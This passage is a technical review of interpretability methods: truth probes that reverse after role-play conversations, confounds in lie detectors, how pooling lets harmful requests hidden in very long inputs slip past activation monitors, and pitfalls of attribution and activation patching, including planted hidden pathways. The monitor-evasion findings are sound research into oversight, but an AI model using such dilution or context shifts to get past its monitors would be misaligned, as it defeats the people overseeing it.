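φ is the sum the probe computes before converting it into a probability, aᵢ⁺ is the factual answer to question qᵢ, and aᵢ⁻ is the non-factual one. If φ is 3 for the factual answer and −2 for the non-factual one, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes these values to −1 and 2, the question adds −3. A negative margin means that, on balance, the probe rates the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones.

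Like the AUC, the margin does not reflect changes that affect both answers equally, so a probe with a fixed threshold can misclassify inputs even when the margin is large.

### Opposite day

The first test used a three-turn prompt. The user says that today is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer, then two example questions follow with false answers, such as that the Earth is larger than the Sun. The margin on held-out science questions dropped after the announcement and turned negative after the examples. A direction fitted on ethics questions reversed in the same way, as did both directions in another model, Qwen3 14B.

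Lampinen and colleagues did not conclude that the model's representation of facts had reversed. Developers train chatbots to answer factually, so in a neutral prompt the factual answer is also the answer the model is supposed to give. A probe fitted only on neutral prompts cannot separate the two, just as a probe cannot separate harm from the phrase "How to" if they always occur together.

They therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training set, still labelled by the real facts, and refitted the probe. The new direction, which they used for the conversations that follow, had to separate factual from non-factual answers whether or not the prompt reversed the model's behaviour. They also chose the layer partly by how well the probe did on generic questions inside those same conversations. A user facing a new conversation would not have that advantage.

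### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

One conversation, taken from earlier research, is about a chatbot's own consciousness. In the other, the chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The researchers added the second conversation because its questions have less ambiguous answers. Whether a language model has conscious experiences is disputed, but the study counts denying them as the factual answer.

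The researchers replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had written them, though it had not. In both, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions on the topic turned negative. This happened at every layer where the probe could reliably detect factuality.

Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way. The table shows how often they were factual:

| Questions | No prior conversation | After opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
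|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

After the chakras conversation, the model got every question about chakras wrong, and the probe tended to rate those wrong answers as the factual ones. Anyone using the probe as a monitor would therefore have been likely to miss the errors. A spot check with general facts would not have revealed the problem, because both the probe and the model still did well on them.

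Several variations help to narrow down the cause:

- **Live conversation.** The researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, changing the user's messages only where its replies required it. The direction reversed as it had in the replay.
- **Debate.** In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth with the side being argued.
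- **Stories.** A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun barely changed the margin. A story about a language model that gains consciousness, and has the same name as the tested model, changed it somewhat more, but much less than the conversations did. The request for the Sun story asked for ten pages, so a long text on a strange topic is not enough to reverse the direction.
- **Correction.** The researchers added one turn to the chakras conversation in which the user reveals an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin on chakras recovered substantially but not completely. The margin on generic questions fell, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly.
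- **Model size.** The 12B version of Gemma 3 showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4B version showed little change. The smallest model may simply make less use of context.

Contrast-Consistent Search, which trains probes without labels, did no better. In 70 of 100 runs, it found a direction that correctly classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions in a neutral prompt. After a conversation, these directions often did worse than chance, sometimes even on generic questions.

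The evidence covers only a few conversations, because each needs its own set of questions. Asking a test question may also change the model's state. The study does not identify the mechanism behind the reversals.

### Steering in a changed context

Lampinen and colleagues tested steering with a direction fitted at the token just before the answer, where it predicted whether the model would say "Yes" or "No". In a neutral prompt, pushing the activation along this direction made "Yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation, the same push made "Yes" less likely on questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, the push still worked roughly as intended.

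An engineer who had checked the intervention only in the consciousness conversation would therefore have been wrongly reassured about other long contexts. The experiment does not show whether the factuality direction itself influences answers, because the researchers fitted that direction at a later token.

### Did the direction ever track truth?

The probe may have tracked something that usually accompanies truth, such as the answer the model is expected to give, rather than truth itself. The table fits this explanation fairly well, since the margin reversed on the topics where Gemma's answers reversed and not on the others. The refit rules out only the version of this confound that opposite-day prompts expose.

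von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such confounds directly. They had three models, including Gemma 3 27B, answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then placed the true and the false answer under the same character prompt, so that a probe could not score well by recognising the prompt.

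They also built a test in which the correct answer breaks an instruction. A user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe must compare "(13)" with "[11]". The table gives the AUC for Llama 3.3 70B, where 0.5 is chance:

| Training data of the probe | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the character prompt | Correct answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
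| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Statements plus questions with forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first four probes tended to rate the answer that followed the instruction as the true one. Von Klinski and colleagues built the fifth to avoid this. Its training data include questions where the prompt requires the wrong answer, but the labels are based on which answer is factually correct. Its AUC on the character prompts was at least 0.900 in all three models.

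But tracking compliance does not fully explain the failures under character prompts. The fourth probe had the worst score on the compliance test but did well under the character prompt. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all the tests for confounds but scored only 0.171 under the character prompt.

A probe may also track how firmly a model sticks to its answer. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, fitted a probe to predict whether a model's first answer was correct, then left it unchanged for the rest of the conversation. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose both when a wrong answer became right and when a wrong answer stayed wrong. When the user only asked the model to answer again, the score rose on 79 of the 80 distinct questions that the model got wrong both times. On new questions, the result held only for Qwen2.5-7B, though Llama-3-8B gave some support. It may therefore explain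 some reversals, but it is not a general law.

If the probe was tracking a confound all along, its label was wrong from the start, but better training data could fix it.

### A role, or a change in what the model treats as true

Lampinen and colleagues instead favour the explanation that the direction follows the role the model is playing. This accounts for the swings during the debate, the partial recovery after one critical turn and the weak effect of stories, in which the model narrates instead of taking a side. It also explains why replaying another model's words works as well as a live conversation. If so, a high score means "true for the character now speaking", and a user who wants to know what is true must first identify that character.

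Role-play does not reverse every truth probe, though. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical people such as Darwin. They used a truth probe to score false statements the person would have accepted, such as that light travels through an ether. Prompts and example answers changed what the model said but barely moved these statements towards the true side of the probe. The statements still scored higher than comparable falsehoods the person would have rejected, so the role had some effect.

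Their set-up differs from the Gemma conversations in that they used another model, fitted the probe on plain statements, and put the test statements in the user's message. They report that putting the statements in the model's own message made no significant difference, so the different result may come from the model, the probe or the conversations themselves.

The third explanation is that the model's representation of truth changed. Sturgeon and colleagues give examples of such a change after further training. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, training the model on a character's answers raised the scores of that character's false beliefs by only 0.05. A more intensive form of character training raised them by 0.12. Training on bad medical advice, which makes models misbehave well beyond medicine, raised the scores of falsehoods that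 deny or endorse historical atrocities by 0.28.

The models' behaviour mostly agreed with the probe's scores. When a user questioned a false claim, the model trained on a character's answers defended the claim 14% of the time, and the model trained on bad advice defended it 56% of the time. The result for intensive character training is harder to interpret, because that model defended false claims 62% of the time although its probe scores changed much less.

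If the direction for truth has rotated, a probe fitted on the old direction no longer works, and the user needs labelled examples from the new context to fit another. If instead the model now represents different claims as true, the probe still correctly identifies which claims those are, but the user can't rely on it to check facts, and refitting it won't help.

The quick reversals in the Gemma conversations are evidence against a lasting change and fit role-play best, but they do not rule out a confound that the opposite-day refit missed. The probe by von Klinski and colleagues would be a good test, because it still separated true from false answers in Gemma 3 27B under character prompts. But they tested it only on single-turn conversations, and the opposite-day refit, which used a similar idea, failed in longer ones.

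### Changes without a dramatic role

A direction can also shift without role-play. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that even context irrelevant to a sentence's truth had a sizeable effect on the sentence's position along probe directions. Formatting alone can matter. When Sturgeon and colleagues moved held-out statements from plain text into a chat format, their probe fell to chance at layers 24 to 30 of Llama, though at layer 56 it still ranked true statements above false ones, with an AUC of 0.92.

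Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured the rotation in four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement they instructed the model to support or refute it, and took the difference v between the activations for the true and the false completion. They did this with and without a relevant text in the prompt and computed the angle between the two differences:

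θ = arccos[(v_context · v_no context) / (‖v_context‖ ‖v_no context‖)]

The angle was close to 90 degrees in early layers, fell to a minimum above zero in the middle layers, and then levelled off or rose again. Texts that contradicted what the model had learned in training produced larger angles than texts that agreed with it.

The measurement doesn't fully justify the name "truth vector". Swapping which completion counts as true reverses both difference vectors, so the angle between them stays the same. The angle therefore measures how far context rotates the difference between supporting and refuting a statement, regardless of whether the statement is true.

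Similar failures occur with other concepts. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect questions that lack the information needed to answer them. Within a single dataset, the probes had an average AUC of 0.94 to 0.98. The researchers also applied them to 423 conversations in which the user revealed one requirement per turn, and asked at each turn whether the model had enough information.

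In three of four models, the AUC at middle and late layers was between 0.20 and 0.55. Values below 0.5 mean that the probes tended to rank incomplete requests as more complete than complete ones. When used to decide when to stop asking questions, the probes signaled too early in 74 to 98% of conversations, usually by one or two turns. The direction for incomplete requests was 57 to 81 degrees from every direction found in single questions.

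Probes trained on the conversations themselves reached an AUC of 0.925 to 0.935. But a classifier that only counted words in the user's messages reached 0.91, and one that used only the turn's position in the conversation reached 0.934. Refitting therefore restored the score without showing that the new probe detects missing information. A maths problem that omits a number and a request the user has not finished may also be two different concepts under one label.

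A few extra lines of dialogue can make a probe fail. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied when a model should join a group conversation. It trained a probe on three-line reconstructions of the scenes, and the probe performed near chance on the complete conversations.

### How probes combine the tokens of a long input

Length causes a separate problem, which can occur even when every direction keeps its meaning. A probe that reads a whole text must turn thousands of token scores into one number, a step known as pooling. The simplest method, mean pooling, takes their average:

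score = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ

Suppose a harmful request contains 20 tokens that score 5 each, every other token scores −1, and a text is classified as harmful if its average score is above 0. A text of 100 tokens that contains the request averages (20 × 5 − 80) / 100 = 0.2, just above the threshold. With the same token scores, a text of 10,000 tokens averages (100 − 9,980) / 10,000, or about −0.99, which is close to the −1 that a text with no harmful tokens would score. In general, a text of n tokens averages −1 + 120/n, which is negative for any text longer than 120 tokens.

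Attention pooling gives some tokens more weight than others. For one attention head, which is one set of learned weights, the score is

score = Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ)(v · yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ)

where yⱼ is the activation after a small neural network has processed it, v produces the token's score and q determines its weight. Suppose q · y is 4 for the harmful tokens and 0 for the rest, so each harmful token counts about 55 times as much. The score is then 4.59 in 100 tokens but −0.41 in 10,000. Attention postpones the dilution in this example to about 5,500 tokens, but enough harmless tokens can still outweigh the harmful ones.

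Designs that take a maximum avoid this. Kramár and colleagues, who built the probes for Gemini, propose two:

- **MultiMax** takes the highest-scoring token for each head and adds the results: score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ). In the example with one head, the score is 5 at any length.
- **Max of rolling means** computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens, then takes the highest average. If the 20 harmful tokens are adjacent, some windows contain nothing else, and the score is again 5 at any length.

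Taking the maximum has the opposite weakness, because a longer text gives harmless tokens more chances to score highly by accident. If each token independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens would raise a false alarm about 1% of the time, and one of 100,000 tokens about 63% of the time. Real tokens are not independent, but longer texts still raise more false alarms. Averaging over a window helps because it reduces the influence of a single stray token.

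### Long inputs to Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short prompts and set the thresholds on short prompts too. They then hid requests for cyberattacks before, after or between large collections of computer code. The harmless long prompts that they built in a similar way averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table compares errors before and after the change in length:

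| Pooling method | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum of a running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| MultiMax in training and use | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Max of rolling means | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
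| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Mean and attention pooling missed nearly all the long attacks while raising almost no false alarms, so someone watching only the alarms would not have noticed the failure. In these results, attention pooling triggered too rarely on long inputs, although the paper describes it as triggering too often.

The designs that use a maximum caught nearly all the attacks, but most of them also raised more false alarms. The max of rolling means missed few attacks and raised few false alarms, and the team selected it for further experiments. An automated search that tried about 2,500 designs, starting from an attention probe, also produced variants of MultiMax. The best of them missed 4.8% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.7% of the harmless long prompts. The overall difference between it and the team's selected probe was not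 statistically significant.

Training on long prompts also solved the problem without a new design, but the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory, and training cost 22 times as much.

Comparisons on inputs of ordinary length would have led developers to choose the wrong probe designs. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), attention pooling, mean pooling and a related weighted average performed best. Two designs that used a maximum nearly matched them on only one dataset, perhaps because a few specific words revealed the answer there. Kramár and colleagues also found attention pooling highly effective on public datasets whose training and test texts came from the same source.

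When a direction's meaning changes between turns, a better pooling method does not restore the original meaning. The max of rolling means still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns. The maximum of a running average missed only 5% of them but raised false alarms on 75% of harmless conversations about security.

Pooling also cannot recover information that the model has already diluted in its activations. *LongGuard* (2026) examines safety classifiers that are themselves language models, and measures the share of attention that the token deciding the verdict gave to an unsafe passage. Adding harmless text to lengthen the input from about 250 to 32,000 tokens reduced this share by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 in all six models. Repeating the unsafe passage instead raised the share, so the cause was dilution and not length itself. A probe that reads only the last token of a long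 input could inherit the same weakness, whatever its weights.

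## Attribution and patching: what a removed part is replaced with

Probes read activations without changing them. Attribution and activation patching compare a model's output with and without some part of the input or network. But a network cannot run with values missing. A loan model needs a number in the income field, and each layer needs a full vector from the layer below. Researchers must therefore replace any part they remove, and the result depends on both the part and its replacement.

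Both methods assume that the replacement could occur in the network's normal use. Attribution methods usually also assume that features vary independently, so that one can change while the others stay fixed. Patching also assumes that the replacement does not activate a normally inactive pathway.

### Shapley values and integrated gradients

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. In attribution, the players are the features of an input x. Let b be a baseline input that stands for "nothing here", and let v(S) be the model's output when the features in the set S keep their values from x and all others take their values from b. With n features, the score of feature i is

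φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the set. The first is a weight that turns the sum into an average over all orders in which the features could join. SHAP, a common version, draws the replacement values from the training data and averages the results.

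Integrated gradients moves from b to x in a straight line and adds up how sensitive the output f is to feature i along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

The baseline is often an all-zero input or a black image. Both methods are complete, meaning that the scores of all features add up to the difference between the outputs at x and at the baseline.

### Scores from inputs that never occur

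Consider a model that computes

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 10·x₁·(x₁ − x₂)

and suppose that x₁ and x₂ are always equal in real data, like one measurement stored in two columns. The second term is then always zero, and f equals x₁. To explain the output at (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), the Shapley formula needs four outputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | f | Occurs in real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 11 | no |
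| 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |

If x₁ joins first, the output rises from 0 to 11. If it joins second, the output rises from 0 to 1. Its Shapley value is the average, 6. For x₂ the changes are 0 and −10, so its value is −5. Both values depend on f(1, 0) = 11, an output the model never gives on real data, but they add up to 1, as they should, and nothing about them looks wrong.

Integrated gradients also returns 6 and −5, although every point on its path has x₁ = x₂, so a user who checked the path for impossible inputs would find none. At the point (α, α), the derivatives are 1 + 10α for x₁ and −10α for x₂, which integrate to 6 and −5. Each derivative measures the effect of changing one feature while the other stays fixed, which never happens in real data.

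Replacing 10 with 1,000 would change the scores to 501 and −500 without changing the model's outputs on real data. The training data cannot determine this number, because they contain no point where the features differ.

The scores describe the formula correctly, because lowering x₂ alone at (1, 1) would raise the output. But they are misleading about how the model behaves on the data it actually receives.

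One alternative replaces the missing feature with values that are plausible given the remaining features. In this example, each feature determines the other, and both receive 0.5 (if the average output is 0). But both features would also receive 0.5 if the model computed x₁ and ignored x₂. Realistic replacements avoid implausible inputs, but they can give a feature a score just because it is correlated with one that the model uses.

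### The impossibility theorem

Realistic inputs do not solve every problem. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether a user can tell from attribution scores how the output would change if one feature changed slightly. For example, a loan applicant might want to know whether a higher credit score would help.

With a single feature, completeness forces the score to equal f(x) − f(b). Suppose x = 1 and b = 0. One model's output rises steadily from 0 at b through 1 at x. Another's also starts at 0, but rises to 2 when the feature is 0.5, then falls through 1 at x. Both get a score of 1, but a small increase in the feature from x raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. This can happen even when all the inputs are ordinary, because the score compares x with a distant baseline, while the user is asking about small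 changes around x.

The theorem extends this to many features for methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also requires a model class that contains simple piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks do, and a baseline that includes values outside the neighbourhood in question.

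Now take any two behaviours near x, such as rising and falling, and any rule that chooses between them from the scores alone. Let specificity be the rule's lowest probability of being right among models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity the same for the second. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule can achieve a better trade-off. In particular, a score of zero does not imply that the output is insensitive to the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that treated Shapley values near zero as evidence that eligibility criteria had no effect on survival.

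The theorem is a worst-case result, proving that each rule it covers fails on some models a network could represent, but not that training produces such models. It doesn't cover rules that use other knowledge about the model, or methods that are not complete. The plain gradient, for instance, is reliable for questions about sufficiently small changes. SHAP and integrated gradients are reliable for linear models.

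Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets to see whether trained networks behave better than the worst case. They tested whether the scores could show which way to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model around the input, did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but no method did well on the three image datasets.

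Their advice is to define the question precisely and then run the model on changed inputs. Suppose the output cannot change faster than the feature, and the user wants to know whether changing the feature by up to 5% can move the output by 1%. By their formula, five runs have a 92% chance of detecting such an effect. For ten features that can change together, a 90% chance requires roughly 20,000 runs. The changed inputs still need to be ones that could occur, or this approach would find the same irrelevant 11 at (1, 0).

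### Early tests with faulty models and unusual inputs

Before the theorem, researchers had tested whether a person looking at an explanation would notice something wrong. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues computed heat maps for small pictures of clothing, first with a network trained on such pictures and then with networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, and on general photographs.

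For integrated gradients, maps from the right network and the wrong ones had a visual similarity of 0.67 to 0.70, where 1 means identical, but the correlation between their pixel rankings was within 0.003 of zero. A viewer would still have seen a familiar picture of a garment. This is partly because the factor xᵢ − bᵢ in the formula is zero wherever the picture matches the black baseline, so the map follows the garment's outline whichever network produced it.

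The researchers also showed 54 people heat maps and predictions from dog-breed classifiers and asked whether they would recommend each one for sale. Participants rejected a classifier tested on unfamiliar breeds because its labels were wrong, not because of the maps. For a classifier that relied on the background, most participants said the map highlighted the wrong part of the image, but some still recommended the classifier. People can often check a dog's breed for themselves, so the study does not show how they would use heat maps when they could not judge the predictions.

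In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) tested five visualization methods on 24 image networks with known abnormalities and 12 normal ones, using a measure of visual difference instead of a human viewer. A method counted as detecting an abnormal network if that network's pictures differed from the normal networks' pictures by more than any normal network's did. The five methods detected nearly all the networks whose abnormality also lowered their ordinary accuracy.

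They did much worse on faults that ordinary accuracy would not reveal. No method detected any of the three networks trained without one class of image, or the one trained on blurred faces. Integrated gradients detected all four networks that had learned to use a class number printed on the image, but only one of six with a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the prediction). A method that draws what a layer responds to detected all six networks with backdoors, but only one of the four that used the printed number.

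Denain and Steinhardt then tested whether the heat maps could identify inputs on which a network behaved abnormally. For integrated gradients, the AUC was 0.94 to 0.99 on images with a backdoor trigger, but 0.46 to 0.61 on images from a missing class. Heat maps can therefore expose some unusual inputs, but a normal-looking map is weak evidence that an input is normal. The comparison also requires a set of normal networks trained the same way, which most users do not have.

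### Correlated features

More recent work measures how much correlation between features it takes to distort an explanation. In a 2026 Bank of England blog post, *Explainability in machine learning*, Cickovic and Serafino built artificial datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The quantity to predict was a weighted sum of the features plus noise, so they knew each feature's true importance. The features were independent in one version, while in the other the median absolute correlation between two features was about 0.20, a level they consider typical of credit data.

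They fitted four kinds of model, applied SHAP, LIME and two other methods, and compared the resulting rankings with the true one. With independent features, the rank correlation was close to 1. With correlated features, its median was typically between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some of the 500 repetitions it was negative. Features among the three most important sometimes dropped out of the top ten. A user with one dataset sees a single ranking and cannot tell how close it is to the true one.

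A weakness of the comparison is that the true ranking describes how the data arose, not how each fitted model works. If a model learned to use a correlated substitute for an important feature, an explanation that ranks the substitute highly would be right about the model. The results are therefore a stronger warning against using explanations to learn about the world than against using them to learn about the model.

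Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping correlated features and scoring each group as a whole. In the two-feature example, the group {x₁, x₂} would get a score of 1, which is correct and does not depend on any impossible input. The score does not show how credit is divided within the group, but data in which the two features never differ cannot determine that anyway. However, the groups are difficult to define when many correlations overlap.

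### Baselines that the model meets in training

In a language model, removing a word means replacing it with a zero vector, a random token or a special mask. If training never included such replacements, the change in output partly reflects how the model handles strange input. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, remove this problem by changing the training. Their model, Steerling-8B from the company Guide Labs, learns by reconstructing text in which a mask has replaced some tokens. The mask is therefore a familiar sign for "no information at this position". The score of token i is

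αᵢ = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x with token i masked)

where ℓ is the model's raw score for the output token.

Validity and agreement are separate requirements, though a good baseline can make them easy to confuse. Validity means that the model's training covered the altered input, and agreement means that the scores correctly predict what an intervention will do. Training with masks ensures only validity. For example, if two words carry the same information, masking either one may change nothing because the model can rely on the other. Both words then score about zero, even if masking them together would change the answer completely.

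The method also requires training the model for this purpose, which Madsen and colleagues do from the start. Developers can instead introduce masks during further training of an existing model, though with weaker guarantees. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of comparable open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, so this requirement may be acceptable for a new model. The replacement problem remains for models that have had neither kind of training.

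### Zero, mean and counterfactual patching

Inside the network, the researcher replaces an activation instead of an input feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the standard experiment: copy an activation from a clean run into a corrupted run and measure whether the original behaviour returns. Researchers also patch in the other direction, to see whether a behaviour disappears. They use three main kinds of replacement:

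- **Zero patching** sets the activation to zero.
- **Mean patching** sets it to its average over many inputs.
- **Counterfactual patching** takes it from another input, ideally one that differs in a single controlled respect, such as "The keys" instead of "The key".

Removing a component by zero or mean patching is also known as ablation.

Suppose a component outputs 4 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 6 when it is plural. Zero patching inserts 0, which never occurs. If later layers rely on receiving at least 4, this may drastically change the model's output, even if those layers ignore the difference between 4 and 6. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the model uses the component to distinguish singular from plural. Mean patching inserts 5, which is closer to the natural values but doesn't occur either. Counterfactual patching swaps 4 and 6, which directly tests whether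 the difference matters.

Natural values can form an unnatural combination. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. But taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that the only convex shape that avoids this is a box with sides parallel to the axes, where each number can take any value in its range regardless of the others. Patching part of an activation therefore relies on the same independence that attribution assumes for input features.

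### How far patched activations stray

Grant and colleagues measured how far patched activations were from natural ones in language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, for three patching methods. The first adds the difference between the average activations of two conditions. The second replaces an activation with an SAE's reconstruction of it. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a direction so that swapping an activation's value along it changes the output as intended. With all three, the patched activations were further from natural activations than two samples of natural activations were from each other.

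This distance is harmless to many conclusions if it lies along directions that later layers ignore. But it can also produce the expected answer through the wrong mechanism. Grant and colleagues show this with a small artificial circuit whose three units each output zero or a positive number. The outputs add up to a score, and a positive score means class A. Class A and class B have two natural activations each. The researchers patch the B activations by adding the average of A minus the average of B:

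| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change B to A, but the first does so entirely through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural activation. Someone who looked only at the final score would count the first patch as a success and might conclude that it explains how the circuit recognises class A.

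A possible remedy is to move the patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations. In this circuit, both patched activations then land on the average of the two A activations, and the score falls to 0. Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that the effect occurred because the patched activations strayed from natural ones. But an average of natural activations can be as unnatural as the patch it replaces. Here, the average is not itself classified as A, so the remedy also cancels the effect of the second patch, which worked through a naturally active unit.

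A patch can also look harmless in one context and change the answer in another. In an extended version of the circuit, a fourth number represents the context. The first patched activation gives class A when this number is below 0.75 and class C when it is above. Natural activations give class C only when the number exceeds 1. A test that used only values below 0.75 would miss this difference.

Success rates are a poor guide to these problems. On artificial data, Grant and colleagues trained DAS in two ways, which produced the intended answer in 99.7% and 99.9% of swaps. The distance from natural activations was 0.032 for the first and 0.007 for the second. Training for smaller distances also made the directions work better on classes that DAS had not been trained on, but a hidden pathway can still be active when distances are small.

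### The subspace illusion

The best-known case of the wrong mechanism involves patching along a single direction. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is +1 or −1 depending on a feature of the input, but later layers ignore it. The second affects the output but is 0 on every natural input. Replacing the whole activation (−1, 0) with (1, 0) therefore does not change the output.

A researcher now patches only along the diagonal direction (1, 1). Matching the source's position along this diagonal means adding (1, 1) to (−1, 0), which gives (0, 1). The second number is no longer zero, so the output changes as if the feature had changed. The diagonal appears to carry the feature because the first number correlates with the feature and the second controls the output, although no natural input connects the two.

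Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrated this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, using a language model that had to name the indirect object of a sentence. Patching one direction in an MLP layer changed the model's predictions substantially, although patching the whole layer had no such effect. That difference can warn a researcher, but only if they make both patches. Makelov and colleagues do not conclude that patching directions is useless, and they present a case where it finds the feature in the expected place. In the 2024 conference version, they connect the illusion to the puzzling finding that editing a fact in a language model can work well in a place where other methods do not locate that fact.

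*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) shows that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under the definition, so a test based on it may reject good explanations. This is a serious difficulty, because almost any direction has one part that later layers ignore and another that they read, and having both parts cannot by itself make a direction illusory. Whether a direction is illusory depends on whether natural inputs produce the effect through the same pathway, which nobody knows in advance in an ordinary network.

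### Planting hidden pathways to find out

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created cases with a known answer by adding hidden pathways to four language models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models' ordinary behaviour did not change. The researchers then patched activations in two tasks, choosing between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she". If a successful patch stopped working once they switched off the hidden pathway, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

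They first tested whether these cases lay unusually far from natural activations. They also tried a test further along in the network. It forces each later neuron back into the range it has on natural inputs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. The table gives the AUC for identifying which successful patches used the wrong mechanism. The hidden pathway either pushes one existing neuron beyond its usual range or changes 128 neurons that each stay within their usual range.

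| Model and task | Hidden pathway | Distance from nearest natural activation | Forcing later neurons into range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, he/she | one neuron | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| Pythia-6.9B, he/she | 128 neurons | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-6.9B, is/are | one neuron | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-6.9B, is/are | 128 neurons | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, he/she | one neuron | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, he/she | 128 neurons | 0.32 | 0.39 |
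| Qwen2.5-7B, is/are | one neuron | 0.26 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, is/are | 128 neurons | 0.20 | 0.63 |

Distance did poorly throughout. In most rows its AUC is below 0.5, so the wrong-mechanism cases tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway can change the decision after a small, ordinary-looking shift, while a genuine success often needs a larger one.

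This result casts doubt on a safeguard in *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models, which score the answers of other models. The library computes each patched activation's Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the average relative to the natural variation in each direction. It flags distances above 2, and labels a flagged patch harmful if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the two runs. In Liu and Chen's tests, the AUC of Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.28 to 0.82. The threshold is also questionable, because a natural activation with d dimensions typically has a distance of about √d, or 28 for 768 dimensions. A limit of 2 would therefore flag almost every natural activation unless it has very few dimensions.

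Forcing later neurons into range works well when the hidden pathway drives an individual neuron to unusual values, but often fails when only the combination of 128 values is unusual. A variant that first moves later activations towards natural combinations raised the AUC to between 0.73 and 0.85 on three of the four 128-neuron rows, but only to 0.48 for Qwen on "he" and "she".

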